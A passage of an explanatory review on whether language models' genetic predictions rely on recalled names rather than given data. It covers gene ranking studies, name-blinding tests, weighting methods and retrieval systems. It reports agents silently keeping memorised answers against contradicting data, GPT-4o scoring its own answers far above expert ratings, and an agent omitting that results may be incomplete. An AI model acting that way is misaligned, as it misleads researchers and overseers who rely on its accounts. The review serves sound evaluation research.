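Suppose a prediction depends on knowing the genes of 20 variants. The table uses GPT-4o's scores from Lu and Cosgun's tests, which were about 2% for random variants and 68% for heavily studied genes, given the position.

| Chance of knowing each gene | Average number known | Chance of knowing at least one | Chance of knowing all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 33% | Practically zero |
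| 68% | 13.6 | Practically 100% | 0.04% |

The average is the number of variants multiplied by the chance of knowing each one. The chance of knowing none of the 20 variants is 0.98^20, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of knowing at least one.

That calculation assumes the variants are independent, so that recalling the gene for one makes the model no more likely to recall the gene for another. This is unlikely to be exactly true, because a single paper in the training data may cover several of the variants. In the most extreme case, the model would recall all 20 genes 2% of the time and none the other 98%. The average would still be 0.4 genes, but the chance of recalling at least one would fall from 33% to 2%.

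Suppose that four of the 20 variants influence a disease and the model has to pick four. It picks every relevant variant whose gene it can recall and fills the remaining places at random. A model that can't recall any of the genes will find 0.8 of the four on average. One that recalls 2% of them will find 0.85, which is barely better than chance, and one that recalls 68% will find about 2.9. In all three cases, the researcher receives only a list of four variants, which doesn't show which ones were guesses.

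The example understates the problem because it treats a missing fact as harmless. In practice, the model may wrongly place an irrelevant variant in a relevant gene and confidently pick it. If such mistakes are random, they lower accuracy, but repeating the process and combining the results can cancel some of them out, as FREEFORM tries to do.

Repeating a prediction doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake each time. Suppose it tends to answer "LRRK2" whenever a question mentions Parkinson's disease and an unfamiliar rsID. Then the model will choose the same wrong variant in 20 runs, and that consistency will make the choice look more reliable. The best evidence for this kind of bias comes from studies in which models name genes.

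### Naming the gene behind an association

A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people to find places in the genome, called loci, where variants are linked to a trait. A locus often contains several genes, and the one nearest the variant isn't always the one that affects the trait. For example, variants in the gene FTO that are linked to obesity act on IRX3, a more distant gene.

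*V2G* (Baichoo, Sarkar and Wang, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to choose among the candidate genes at each locus. The system gathers evidence from databases and combines it into a score. GPT-5.2 receives this score and a few yes-or-no facts about each gene. The table shows how often each method ranked the reference gene first at the 135 loci in the main test.

| Method | Correct gene ranked first |
|---|---|
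| Nearest gene | 61.5% |
| Evidence score alone | 71.1% |
| Open Targets L2G, a specialised prediction tool | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with the evidence | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with only the trait and gene names | 86.4% |

GPT-5.2 did better without the evidence. On these 135 loci, the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but it was clearer on a larger set of 182. Baichoo and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 outperformed the evidence score by recalling genes it already associated with the trait, and that giving it the score mostly made its predictions worse.

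One example is a locus linked to LDL cholesterol. The evidence score favoured TDRD15, which is closer to the variant, but GPT-5.2 chose APOB in all five runs. APOB was the correct gene, and a biochemist would have chosen it too, because it encodes the main structural protein of LDL particles. But one of the model's explanations also cited a "lipid eQTL", meaning a variant that affects gene activity in a tissue relevant to blood fats. The prompt hadn't named any tissue, so the model had apparently inferred it from the trait.

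A model can also follow bad evidence instead of the facts it recalls. In a test that paired each gene's name with another gene's evidence, GPT-5.2 usually chose the name next to the highest score, and its accuracy fell to 28.4%.

Drug developers and geneticists would find such a system most useful for identifying genes that nobody has yet linked to the trait, but there is no sign that this one does so. The team checked the 115 loci where GPT-5.2 disagreed with the reference answer. Data on mutant mice and human diseases supported GPT-5.2's choice no more often than they supported another candidate picked at random.

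### Ranking genes from a patient's symptoms

Sequencing the genome of a patient with a rare disease can turn up dozens of genes with suspicious variants, and doctors have to decide which to investigate first. In *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*, Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues (2025) gave three older models a patient's symptoms and a list of 5 to 100 genes to rank.

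GPT-4 ranked the right gene first among 25 candidates in 78% of cases from a Saudi database, compared with 66% for the specialised program Exomiser. But the language models often failed to return the list they were given. The table shows results for one of the datasets. The detailed prompt included instructions on how to rank the genes and to include only those on the list.

| Model | Prompt | Left out at least one gene | Added at least one gene |
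|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Simple | 42.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | Detailed | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Simple | 56.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Detailed | 46.4% | 30.4% |
| Falcon 180B | Simple | 44.0% | 6.8% |
| Falcon 180B | Detailed | 12.0% | 30.8% |

On this dataset, the detailed prompt reduced omissions but made all three models more likely to add genes, despite an instruction not to. On two other datasets, it increased GPT-4's omissions from 15% of cases to about 25%. Kafkas and colleagues count both errors as hallucinations, although leaving out a gene isn't a false statement. Omission may be the more dangerous error, because a doctor who works through the ranking will never reach the missing gene.

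The explanations were a separate problem. The team ran GPT-4 on 32 families with undiagnosed diseases and had experts review its reasons for ranking each gene highly. The experts rated the explanations 3.8 out of 5 on average for truthfulness, but only 2.1 for relevance to the patient's symptoms. Some of the false ones were convincing:

- GPT-4 said that GPR107 is a receptor for glucose. The protein does belong to the receptor family that GPT-4 named, and it may influence glucose metabolism, but the team found no evidence that it binds glucose.
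- It linked SMPD3 to Legg-Perthes disease, a childhood hip disorder that one patient had. The gene known for that link is COL2A1.
- It invented a "TOR3A syndrome" with symptoms like the patient's. A related gene, TOR1A, causes a real movement disorder.
- It linked MYH4 to deafness, which is a feature of variants in MYH14.

The last two errors show the drawback of informative names. Similar symbols often belong to related genes, so a model can attribute one gene's disease to another. An rsID doesn't encourage this particular mistake.

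GPT-4 was still useful for these families. In the five with a known diagnosis, it ranked the correct gene in its top five every time, while Exomiser did so twice. A model can therefore rank the right gene highly while giving a false explanation. Even a persuasive explanation is poor evidence that the ranking is right.

### Bias towards well-studied genes

Models seem to do much worse when they have to name the candidate genes themselves. *Assessing the Utility of Large Language Models for Phenotype-Driven Gene Prioritization* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 276 patients with known diagnoses. Each model received a description of the patient's symptoms and had to list the 10 or 50 most likely genes. GPT-4 was the best of the five, but its lists included the right gene only about 16% of the time, and specialised programs did better.

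The GPT models named some genes disproportionately often. FOXG1, a gene linked to a severe brain disorder, appeared in 22% of the top-10 lists and 29% of the top-50 lists, although none of the patients had that diagnosis. GPT-4 never correctly named 104 of the 165 genes that caused a patient's disease. One gene it missed was TAF1, which specialised programs found almost every time.

Kim and colleagues compared the models' performance with the number of Google Scholar results for each gene. The models did well on MECP2 (57,700 results) and TP53 (381,000), and never found DHX30 (1,010) or WDR26 (972). One exception is that the models often got CDKL5 right, though it had fewer results than TAF1 (8,180 compared with 9,950). This may be because many papers about TAF1 concern its basic role in switching genes on and don't mention the disease.

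Some of the suggested genes didn't exist at all. GPT-3.5 started with OPA1, a real gene, and continued in sequence up to OPA50.

A preference for well-studied genes can be reasonable. Doctors also consider common causes first, and a gene with thousands of papers on a symptom is often a better guess than one with none. But the patients who most need help with a diagnosis are often those whose disease is caused by a little-studied gene, and the same preference ranks that gene lower among the candidates.

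The bias can also make test results look better than a model's performance on real patients. Kafkas and colleagues built each candidate list by combining the gene responsible for the disease with randomly chosen human genes. Most human genes have no known link to disease, so the correct gene would often have been the most familiar one on the list. A model could score well by choosing genes it associates with disease, even if it made little use of the patient's symptoms. For a real patient, the other candidates may include several well-known disease genes.

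Even testing on new data may not remove this advantage. Kafkas and colleagues used ClinVar variants added after GPT-4's training ended, to check that it wasn't relying on cases it had already seen. But they gave GPT-4 the name of the gene rather than the variant, plus the symptoms of a disease already catalogued for that gene. GPT-4 could therefore have read about the gene and its disease many times, even though the variant was new to ClinVar.

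When a model relies on recalled facts, its accuracy on familiar items can be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 test cases involve well-known genes, and a model gets 80% of those right but only 10% of the other ten. Its overall accuracy is 73%, but a laboratory that uses it to study genes without an established link to disease should expect something closer to 10%.

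## How can a researcher test whether a prediction rests on real knowledge?

A model can make a correct prediction by analysing the data in its prompt, by recalling true facts about the named items, or by repeating an answer it read in training. The output may look the same in each case, so to tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change the names or the data and see whether the prediction changes.

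### Replacing names with codes

The simplest test is to replace every name with a neutral code and run the prediction again. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, gave Claude figures on 100 genes and asked it to rank the 20 best drug targets from those figures alone. Claude did this twice for each of four cancers, once with gene names and once with codes such as Gene_088. On average, 16% of the top 20 changed. In colorectal cancer, KRAS ranked fifth as a code and first under its own name. Claude justified the higher rank by citing existing drugs, which were not in the figures.

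The fact about KRAS is true and relevant to choosing a drug target, so the test shows that names had an influence but not that the influence was harmful. Some of the 16% may also be due to chance, because Cuccarese ran each version only once per cancer.

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested AI agents, which write and run their own analysis code, on 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, and included a check for chance. Three Claude models averaged 95% with the data and 83% without it. In one run, Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed it was missing, chose it anyway and got full marks.

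They then edited the data to support a different answer. On the ten questions about genes, agents switched to the new answer in 58% of runs when they saw gene names and in 93% when they saw codes. Edits that left the evidence intact changed answers no more often than running the agent again. The agents could therefore analyse the data, but they often kept a remembered answer when the data contradicted it. A biologist might also distrust data that contradict established findings, but in most runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict.

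Models sometimes use the data they are given. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), language models chose which genes to test in a series of CRISPR experiments, which alter genes to see what they do. All the models did worse when the researchers removed the labels showing which earlier choices had worked.

### How hidden names can mislead

Hiding names removes useful knowledge along with memorised answers. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict cuts in companies' credit ratings from financial texts. Predictions were much better with the original texts than with anonymised ones, and the team found that memory of later events didn't explain the difference. The names and numbers had helped the models understand the rest of the text.

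A drop in accuracy may come partly from the unfamiliar format of the codes. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that placeholders seemed to severely disrupt a task in which models had to combine several sources.

The opposite problem is that a model may still recognise the item. Cuccarese points out that a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS. In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026), hiding only the name of a chemical property did nothing to stop models from recalling memorised values. Transforming the values but still giving the name stopped only the weaker models, while full blinding stopped the stronger ones too.

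rsIDs suit this test better than most names because they have no meaning to lose. If a model chooses variants equally well from codes and from real rsIDs, it probably isn't using any knowledge of those variants.

### What GenoMorph's test proves about reasoning

In *GenoMorph*, Halder, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reason about disease or only recall which gene goes with which disease. Their questions, drawn from a database of molecular pathways called KEGG, each described a genetic change and asked for the disease. The team replaced all gene and molecule names with codes but left the DNA sequences unchanged.

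| Model | Input | Accuracy with names | Accuracy with codes | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Text | 89.0% | 49.3% | 55% |
| BioReason, fine-tuned | Text and DNA | 90.7% | 60.3% | 67% |
| BioReason, with reinforcement learning | Text and DNA | 82.8% | 51.7% | 63% |
| GenoMorph, final version | Text and DNA | 97.6% | 94.8% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, no training on the task | Text | 61.4% | 12.8% | 21% |
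| Gemini, no training on the task | Text | 70.3% | 8.6% | 12% |

Qwen3, which had only text, lost about 40 percentage points, so it clearly depended on the names. It could have used them to retrieve memorized answers or to reason, since reasoning also requires knowledge of what the genes do. For example, working out what happens when a kinase fails requires knowing which gene encodes it.

GenoMorph's small loss doesn't prove that it reasons about pathways either. Each gene had the same code in the training and test data. If BRCA1 was gene_1 in training, it was gene_1 in the test too, so a trained model could simply learn which disease goes with gene_1. This may be why Qwen3 kept more of its accuracy than GPT-4o and Gemini. The paper lists Qwen3 as untrained in one place and trained in another, but it was probably trained, given its high scores. Halder and colleagues don't say whether any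 genes appeared in both the training and test data.

DNA can also identify a gene, as a name does, and the roughly 2,000 letters GenoMorph receives around each variant are usually enough. But access to DNA wasn't sufficient by itself. An early version of GenoMorph scored 93% with names and only 56% with codes. A change in training then raised the score with codes to 90%.

A stricter test would put all of a gene's variants in the training data or all of them in the test data. The model then could not learn a test gene's disease from the gene's code or DNA during this training.

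### Shuffling names among variables

A researcher can also give each variable another variable's name. A model that relies on names will then tend to choose the wrong columns.

Memar and colleagues did this in a study of 18 datasets. They used ten to train versions of Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, two to choose between those versions, and six for the final tests. On those six, the original Qwen model chose variables when they were labelled with their real names, with codes, and with shuffled names.

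The team hid the names of the dataset and the outcome but left each column's summary figures unchanged. They also kept the number of chosen variables the same in all three conditions. Otherwise, changing the names could have changed how many variables were chosen, and a larger set may predict better just because it contains more information.

Real names helped most on the three datasets with a numerical outcome. Variables chosen using real names explained 56% of the variation on average, compared with 36% for variables chosen using codes. Most of that gain came from a dataset on Parkinson's symptoms, where names raised the figure from 30% to 71%. On the three classification datasets, names raised the average AUC only from 0.759 to 0.775.

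Shuffling the column names hurt the house-price predictions because Qwen chose columns by name, and the shuffled names were attached to the wrong data. The names it chose with real and shuffled labels had a Jaccard overlap of 0.36, but the two lists shared no actual columns of data.

On the other two numerical datasets, the published averages imply that predictions made with shuffled names explained about 32% of the variation, compared with 11% for codes. A wrong name can be assigned to a useful column by chance, so the test is worth repeating with several shuffles.

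Memar and colleagues limited three statistical methods to about a third of the variables and fitted them only on training data. These methods still beat the better of the two retrained Qwen models on five of the six datasets. The naming test covered only one fairly small model, so larger models may respond differently.

### Adding controls and asking for the facts

Another test is to add variables that can't be relevant and see whether the model picks them. In *LMPriors*, Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022) mixed variables from unrelated datasets and asked GPT-3 which ones mattered. GPT-3 separated housing variables from wine variables perfectly. When the team mixed census variables into a breast cancer dataset, GPT-3 kept age and gender from the census, but both are relevant to breast cancer, so they were poor controls.

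Invented rsIDs would make better controls. Earlier tests used invented items to see whether a model would admit ignorance, but here a researcher would check whether the model chooses them. For example, the researcher could add 20 invented rsIDs to a list of real ones. If the model picks both kinds at the same rate, its choices show no sign of knowledge about the real variants. The invented numbers should fall within the range dbSNP has used, or the model could reject them for being too high. The researcher also needs to check that none of them exists.

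A researcher can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, which gene each variant is in and what it does. If the predictions rest on recalled facts, they should be more accurate for variants the model describes correctly. But models often fail to state facts they have stored, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, and a model that answers correctly may still not have used the fact in its prediction.

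### Using outcomes published after training

A model can't have memorised an outcome that became public only after its training data ended. Tests on newer outcomes therefore rule out the simplest form of recall, provided the model can't search the web.

Kafkas and colleagues used new ClinVar variants, but the links between the variants' genes and diseases were already known. A test of whether a model can discover such links has to use links that are new. But new links may involve less-studied genes, so lower accuracy on them could mean that the questions are harder.

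Comparing a model's results on old and new data can help. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* compared three older datasets with one that was certainly not in the models' training data, and found the same pattern of results. This suggests that the models hadn't memorised most of the older values, though they could still have learned general associations.

### Letting data decide how much to trust the model

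These tests show whether a model's knowledge matters, but a researcher still has to decide how much weight to give it. *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (Zhang, Sagan and colleagues, January 2026) introduces Statsformer, a method that sets this weight from data.

1. A language model gives each variable *j* a relevance score, *v*[*j*].
2. Statsformer turns the scores into settings for four standard prediction methods. In LASSO, each variable gets a penalty of (*v*[*j*] + ε)^(−α), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A larger penalty makes LASSO more likely to drop the variable.
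3. It trains each method with α set to 0, 1 and 2. At α = 0, all penalties are equal and the scores have no effect. At α = 1, a variable with a score of 0.9 has a penalty of about 1.1 and one with a score of 0.1 has a penalty of 10. At α = 2, the penalties are about 1.2 and 100.
4. It divides the people in the data into groups and predicts each group's outcomes with models trained on the others.
5. It finds the mixture of models that makes these predictions most accurate, then retrains the models on everyone. The final prediction is Σ π[*l*] *f*[*l*](*x*), where *f*[*l*] is one of the models and π[*l*] is its share of the mixture.

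If the scores are useless, the mixture can rely on models that ignore them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error satisfies:

error ≤ error of the best possible mixture + *c* × √(*K* × log(*LK*/δ) ÷ *n*) + a retraining allowance

Here *n* is the number of people, *K* is the number of groups, *L* is the number of models, and *c* depends on how the method measures error. Halving the middle term takes four times as many people.

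The team tested Statsformer on eight datasets, using scores from OpenAI's o3, and compared it with the same mixture of methods without scores. The scores cut errors by 26% on a leukaemia dataset with 189 patients and 1,000 genes. On the other seven datasets, the average reduction was between 0% and 5%. When the team inverted the scores, so that the least relevant variables got the highest scores, Statsformer did about as well as the version without scores.

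### A sparsity prior

Scores that are partly right may be harder to reject than inverted ones. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, found this problem in LLM-Lasso, an earlier method that also uses validation to decide how strongly scores affect LASSO's penalties. In simulations with mediocre scores, LLM-Lasso's estimation error was up to about 1.6 times that of ordinary LASSO. They didn't test Statsformer.

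Their own method, published in May 2026, uses the scores to set the probability that each variable matters before the data are taken into account:

θ[*j*] = *s* × *w*[*j*]^η ÷ (average of *w*^η over all variables)

The language model gives each variable a score *w*[*j*] from 1 to 5. The parameter *s* is the overall share of variables expected to matter, and η controls how much the scores count. Suppose 100 of 1,000 variables score 5, the rest score 1, and *s* is 2%.

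| η | Probability for a score of 5 | Probability for a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 0.6% |

These probabilities go into a spike-and-slab model, which gives each variable either no effect (the spike) or an effect from a wide range of possible sizes (the slab). The method estimates η from the data, starting with a 50% chance that η is zero and dividing the rest among ten positive values. Larger values of η become more likely if the variables that fit the data tend to have high scores; otherwise, η moves towards zero.

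In the simulations, only 20 of 1,000 variables mattered. Good scores cut the estimation error to about a quarter, and random scores left it almost unchanged. Skinner and colleagues describe the method as robust to misleading scores, but the scores in these simulations ranged from random to perfect, so none were worse than random.

They also predicted a marker of kidney injury after heart surgery, using scores from GPT-5.2 and over 1,000 variables. In five groups of 163 to 265 patients, the method reduced the spike-and-slab model's error by 5% on average. Some of the gains were small enough to be due to chance. When GPT-5.2 estimated the probabilities directly and the model used them without adjustment, errors rose in all five groups, by as much as 49%.

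The patient records were unpublished, so GPT-5.2 couldn't have memorised them. But the paper cites a 2022 article on predicting kidney injury as its source for the database, and GPT-5.2 could have learned from that article which variables were useful.

### Can validation catch false facts about rare variants?

A validation set is unlikely to expose a false fact about a variant that hardly anyone in it carries. The Parkinson's variant rs34637584 has a frequency of about 0.0005, and everyone has two copies of chromosome 12, where it is located, so about one person in 1,000 carries it. About a third of random samples of 1,000 people would contain no carriers.

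Cross-validation can barely test a variant's estimated effect when the variant has only one carrier. If that carrier is in the training groups, the estimate doesn't directly affect predictions for the remaining group, because nobody in it has the variant. If the carrier is in the group being predicted, the training groups contain no carriers from which to estimate the effect.

A few more carriers may not be enough. If 30% of carriers develop the disease, which is within the range of estimates in ClinVar, there is still a 17% chance that none of five carriers will develop it. A false claim that the variant is harmless would then appear to fit the data.

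Both methods also apply one setting, α or η, to the scores of all variables. If a language model is right about common variants and wrong about rare ones, the common variants may lead to a high setting, which also gives more weight to the false scores for rare variants. Statsformer's guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it covers average error. A wrong prediction for one person in 1,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, however serious it is for that person.

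Researchers can get more carriers by studying affected families or by combining rare variants in the same gene. They could also use a separate setting for rare variants, though neither team tested this. With only a handful of carriers, researchers will probably learn more by checking the model's claim against a database record than by testing its predictions.

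## Does looking the identifier up solve the problem?

Looking an identifier up nearly always works when the system directly queries a database whose records have a field for the answer, such as the gene an rsID belongs to. It works much less well when the system searches ordinary web pages or has to find a code from a description. Even when the prompt includes the right paper, models often misjudge its evidence.

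### One question, step by step

ChatTogoVar answers questions about variants by retrieval. It fetches records and gives them to the model with the question. The table shows how it would handle a geneticist's question about the clinical significance of rs34637584 in ClinVar.

| Step | What the system does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the identifier | Finds an rsID or HGVS name in the question | It finds neither, for example because the user wrote only "the common LRRK2 variant" |
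| Convert it | Turns an HGVS name into a GRCh38 position (an rsID skips this step) | An incomplete name leads to the wrong position or to none |
| Query the database | Requests the record from TogoVar | A mistyped digit brings up another variant's record |
| Build the prompt | Adds the record to a set of instructions | The record lacks the field that the question is about |
| Write the answer | Sends everything to GPT-4o | The model misreads the record or adds a false fact from memory |

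If the system finds no identifier, it sends the question to the model without a record, so the user must again rely on the model's memory. The design makes the other failures possible, but the published results don't show how often they happen.

In April 2025, two healthcare professionals scored answers to 150 questions from ChatTogoVar, GPT-4o alone and VarChat. ChatTogoVar scored highest on 135 questions, VarChat on 10 and GPT-4o on 3, with two ties. ChatTogoVar averaged 7.9 out of 10 for accuracy, compared with 2.4 for GPT-4o. VarChat was at a disadvantage because it gives the same summary of a variant whatever the question.

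The questions covered only 30 variants. Mitsuhashi and colleagues chose variants cited in papers from 2023 or later to make sure that TogoVar had valid records for them. The test therefore can't show what happens when a lookup fails, and it provides little evidence about variants that no paper mentions. Their records should still give the position and any gene, but may contain nothing about disease.

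An empty field is risky because the team instructed the model in the prompt to "use your own knowledge and reasoning" if the record isn't enough, and to indicate when it does so. A careful reader can then see which statements to doubt, but the model may still make those statements up. The published scores don't separate statements based on the record from those based on memory.

The team also had GPT-4o score answers to 1,500 questions, made by combining 50 templates with 30 variants. It rated its own unaided answers 5.9 out of 10 for accuracy, more than twice the rating the professionals gave on the smaller set. A model that wrongly places rs34637584 in PTEN is unlikely to notice the same error in an answer it is scoring.

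### Web search and direct database access

*Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* found that GPT-4o got 99% of Ensembl gene codes wrong from memory but 99% right with web search. Web search barely changed its results on the two tasks that started from a variant's rsID.

The researchers suggest that many websites and papers list gene codes, while many variants are rare and have little or nothing about them online. The facts needed here were online, though, because the correct answers came from NCBI's public website. The team's system, SeqSnap, used NCBI's data to answer every question on both variant tasks. It has GPT-4o classify the question, requests the variant's record through NCBI's interface for programs, and has GPT-4o summarise the result.

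The problem is more likely that search engines don't index most variant records. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave this explanation in *GeneGPT* for the near-zero scores of Microsoft's Bing chatbot on the same two tasks. Their own system, the forerunner of SeqSnap, scored 100% on both. It gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, a few worked examples of requests to NCBI. When Codex wrote the web address of a request followed by an arrow, a program paused it, fetched the data, added the data to the text and let Codex continue.

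The table compares the systems on one gene task and one variant task. SeqSnap's score on gene codes comes from Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues (2026), in *GeneGenie*. GeneGPT was evaluated on an earlier version of the test, which had 50 questions per task.

| System | Source of facts | Ensembl code to gene symbol | rsID to chromosome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Memory | 1% | Almost none right |
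| GPT-4o | Web search | 99% | Almost none right |
| SeqSnap | NCBI databases | 0% | 100% |
| GeneGPT | NCBI databases | 100% | 100% |

SeqSnap and GeneGPT both had access to NCBI, but SeqSnap got every gene code wrong while GeneGPT got every one right. The SeqSnap paper describes routes for variants and DNA sequences but none for gene codes, so SeqSnap probably never sent those questions to a suitable database. A lookup system that works perfectly for one type of identifier can therefore fail completely on another.

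The perfect scores on variants also come from a fairly easy test. The questions and answers came from the database SeqSnap queries, and the gene task left out variants that lie in no gene or in several.

Newer models still need the tools. Abdelsalam and colleagues tested six models on all 1,600 *GeneTuring* questions. The best unaided model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 253 right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 1,158 right with databases and other tools. With tools, the median score for naming a variant's gene was 100%. The scoring required exact matches and penalised correct answers that included extra words, so some low scores may understate the models' knowledge.

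Questions that need several lookups are harder. To give the function of the gene associated with rs983419152, a system has to find the gene and then look up what it does. GeneGPT averaged 50% on three kinds of multi-step question. It often sent requests with the wrong search terms or settings, or failed to pick the answer out of the data that came back. *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) used open models. The most common error there was that a correct request returned data without the answer, and adding web search only partly helped.

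*Precision Grounding* (Du, Nagy and colleagues, 2025) compared web search with database lookup on a more clinical task, summarising 50 variants. GPT-4o either searched the web or received files that a user had retrieved with each variant's ClinVar number. Experts rated accuracy at 4.0 out of 5 with web search and 4.8 with the files. With web search, GPT-4o sometimes summarised the wrong variant, which didn't happen with the files. With either method, it could still overstate how harmful a variant was.

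The summaries were also more complete with the files, scoring 4.9 out of 5 compared with 4.1 without them. But the experts defined a complete summary as one that covered three particular databases, and the files came from those same three.

Some newer AI agents can both search the web and query databases. In *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could search for a database's documentation and then write Python code to query it. GPT-4o's failure with web search therefore doesn't show that such an agent would fail on rsIDs.

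### Why an rsID needs an exact match

A search system can look for the same characters or for a similar meaning. Exact matching typically uses an inverted index, which lists the records that contain each term, like the index of a book. A search for rs34637584 returns only the records that contain that string.

Similarity search converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. It then returns the records whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A search for "shaking hands" can therefore find records about "tremor", but the method works poorly for rsIDs, because their digits have no meaning to compare and unrelated variants can have almost identical rsIDs.

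*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of embeddings with rare names and serial numbers. An embedding often captures what type of thing a question is about but not which specific one, so a search for an rsID could return the record for a different variant. Online shops have the same problem with model numbers. According to *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026), word matching is useful for these, while similarity search helps when buyers and sellers use different words for the same product.

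Exact matching can't connect two names for the same variant unless a record lists both. A search for G2019S will miss a record that contains only the rsID. Systems can reduce this problem by converting the name first, as ChatTogoVar does with HGVS names.

### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

Lu and Cosgun tried both training facts into the model and having it look them up. For retrieval, they built a keyword index of about 190 million records from five sources, including ClinVar, and connected it to GPT-4o. They tested 100 random variants from each source, and every field in every answer was correct.

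After fine-tuning on the full records of just 3,000 variants, GPT-4 got only about 20% of the fields right, even for variants in the training set.

The 100% score also doesn't rule out occasional errors. If 3% of the answers for one source were wrong, a random sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no errors. The test questions identified each variant by chromosome and position, not by rsID, although the index can search for either. The comparison also used two different models, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 80 percentage points, since neither model had much knowledge of variants beforehand.

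Retrieval has an even clearer advantage in cost and time. The index took about 30 hours to build and cost roughly $250 a month in 2024. Fine-tuning on 3,000 variants took four hours and used about a million tokens, at $25 per million. At the same rate, fine-tuning on 190 million records would cost about $1.6 million and take 29 years of continuous training. Developers can also connect an existing index to a new model, whereas they would have to repeat the fine-tuning for each new model.

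Fine-tuning is better suited to facts that follow a pattern, such as which gene a genomic position lies in, and Lu and Cosgun suggest combining it with lookup.

Retrieved records can also supply the facts that a prediction depends on. Lu and Cosgun gave their retrieval system typical symptoms of cystic fibrosis and five rsIDs, only one of which causes the disease. The system identified the right variant and explained its choice. This was a single demonstration, and the other four variants were unrelated to the disease.

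The system could retrieve each variant's frequency, but it still lacked some of the background knowledge that such predictions need. It didn't take into account that variants common in the population tend to be harmless.

### Similarity search for SNOMED CT codes

Retrieval nearly eliminated non-existent codes in the SNOMED CT study, but it lowered the models' scores on the main measures of accuracy. Born and colleagues had each model pick out medical phrases from a discharge summary. Their system then compared the embedding of each phrase with those of SNOMED CT concept names and retrieved the five closest, and the model chose one of them.

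With retrieval, the two Claude models produced one non-existent code each, and GPT-5.2 produced none. The table compares the other results with those from the version where models supplied phrases and codes from memory. Precision is the share of a model's answers that were right, and recall is the share of the expected answers it found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Model | Source of codes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
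|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Memory | 72% | 45% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | Retrieval | 16% | 23% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Memory | 68% | 55% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Retrieval | 20% | 25% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Memory | 72% | 32% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retrieval | 20% | 25% | 22% |

Precision fell even more than recall, partly because the models seem to have labelled many more phrases when they used retrieval. If precision and recall count the same units, GPT-5.2 gave about 0.6 answers per expected answer without retrieval and about 1.5 with it. Some of the extra answers were probably for phrases that the reference annotation leaves unlabelled.

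That can't explain the lower recall, because labelling more phrases should help a model find more expected codes. The right code must often have been either missing from the five candidates or present but not chosen. It's unclear from the study which was more common. Short abbreviations such as MCV were probably hard to retrieve, because the system searched for the phrase without the surrounding sentence.

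With retrieval, scores improved on one measure, which averages over concepts and so gives rare ones as much weight as common ones. For each concept, Born and colleagues calculated how well the text a model labelled with it overlapped with the reference. The average overlap rose from 5–9% to 12–15%. Retrieval may therefore have helped with rare concepts, whose codes the models hadn't memorised, while making results worse on common ones. Part of the rise may come from the disappearance of invented codes, if the scoring counts each one as a concept with no overlap.

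The team always retrieved five candidates and didn't try to find the best settings, so these results don't show that retrieval is a poor method for medical codes in general. KIRI, the dictionary-based system, had an F1 of 78%, though it was trained on similar annotated summaries.

The hardest part of the search is matching a phrase to a code, because the phrase may correspond to several codes or to none. A user who starts from an rsID can skip this step.

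Retrieving documents by meaning is also no substitute for querying a database. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) gave models evidence retrieved from life-science sources. With this evidence, GPT-5.4 answered more questions on average, and the share of its answers that were right stayed the same. Questions about database contents were an exception.

### Lookups that leave something out

A lookup can appear to succeed but omit information that the answer needs. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined how an AI agent used 15 biology databases and tools. They designed 198 test cases around suspected problems and confirmed 91 such failures, so the result isn't a general failure rate.

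ClinVar's overall classification of a variant doesn't count every laboratory's submission. In one failure, the software that connected the agent to ClinVar dropped the field showing which submissions count. If laboratories disagreed about a variant, the agent could give weight to a submission that ClinVar hadn't counted.

Another tool, ChIP-Atlas, returned similar matches when the agent needed exact ones, and so mixed up a protein with its chemically modified form. The agent generally reported obvious errors, such as an unavailable database, but often didn't mention that a list of results might be incomplete.

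### Misreading the right paper

Many questions about a variant can't be answered by copying a single database field. To decide whether a variant causes disease, experts also read papers and judge how strong the evidence is. ClinGen, a programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health, publishes such judgements as short codes. For example, BS3 means that well-established laboratory studies found no damaging effect.

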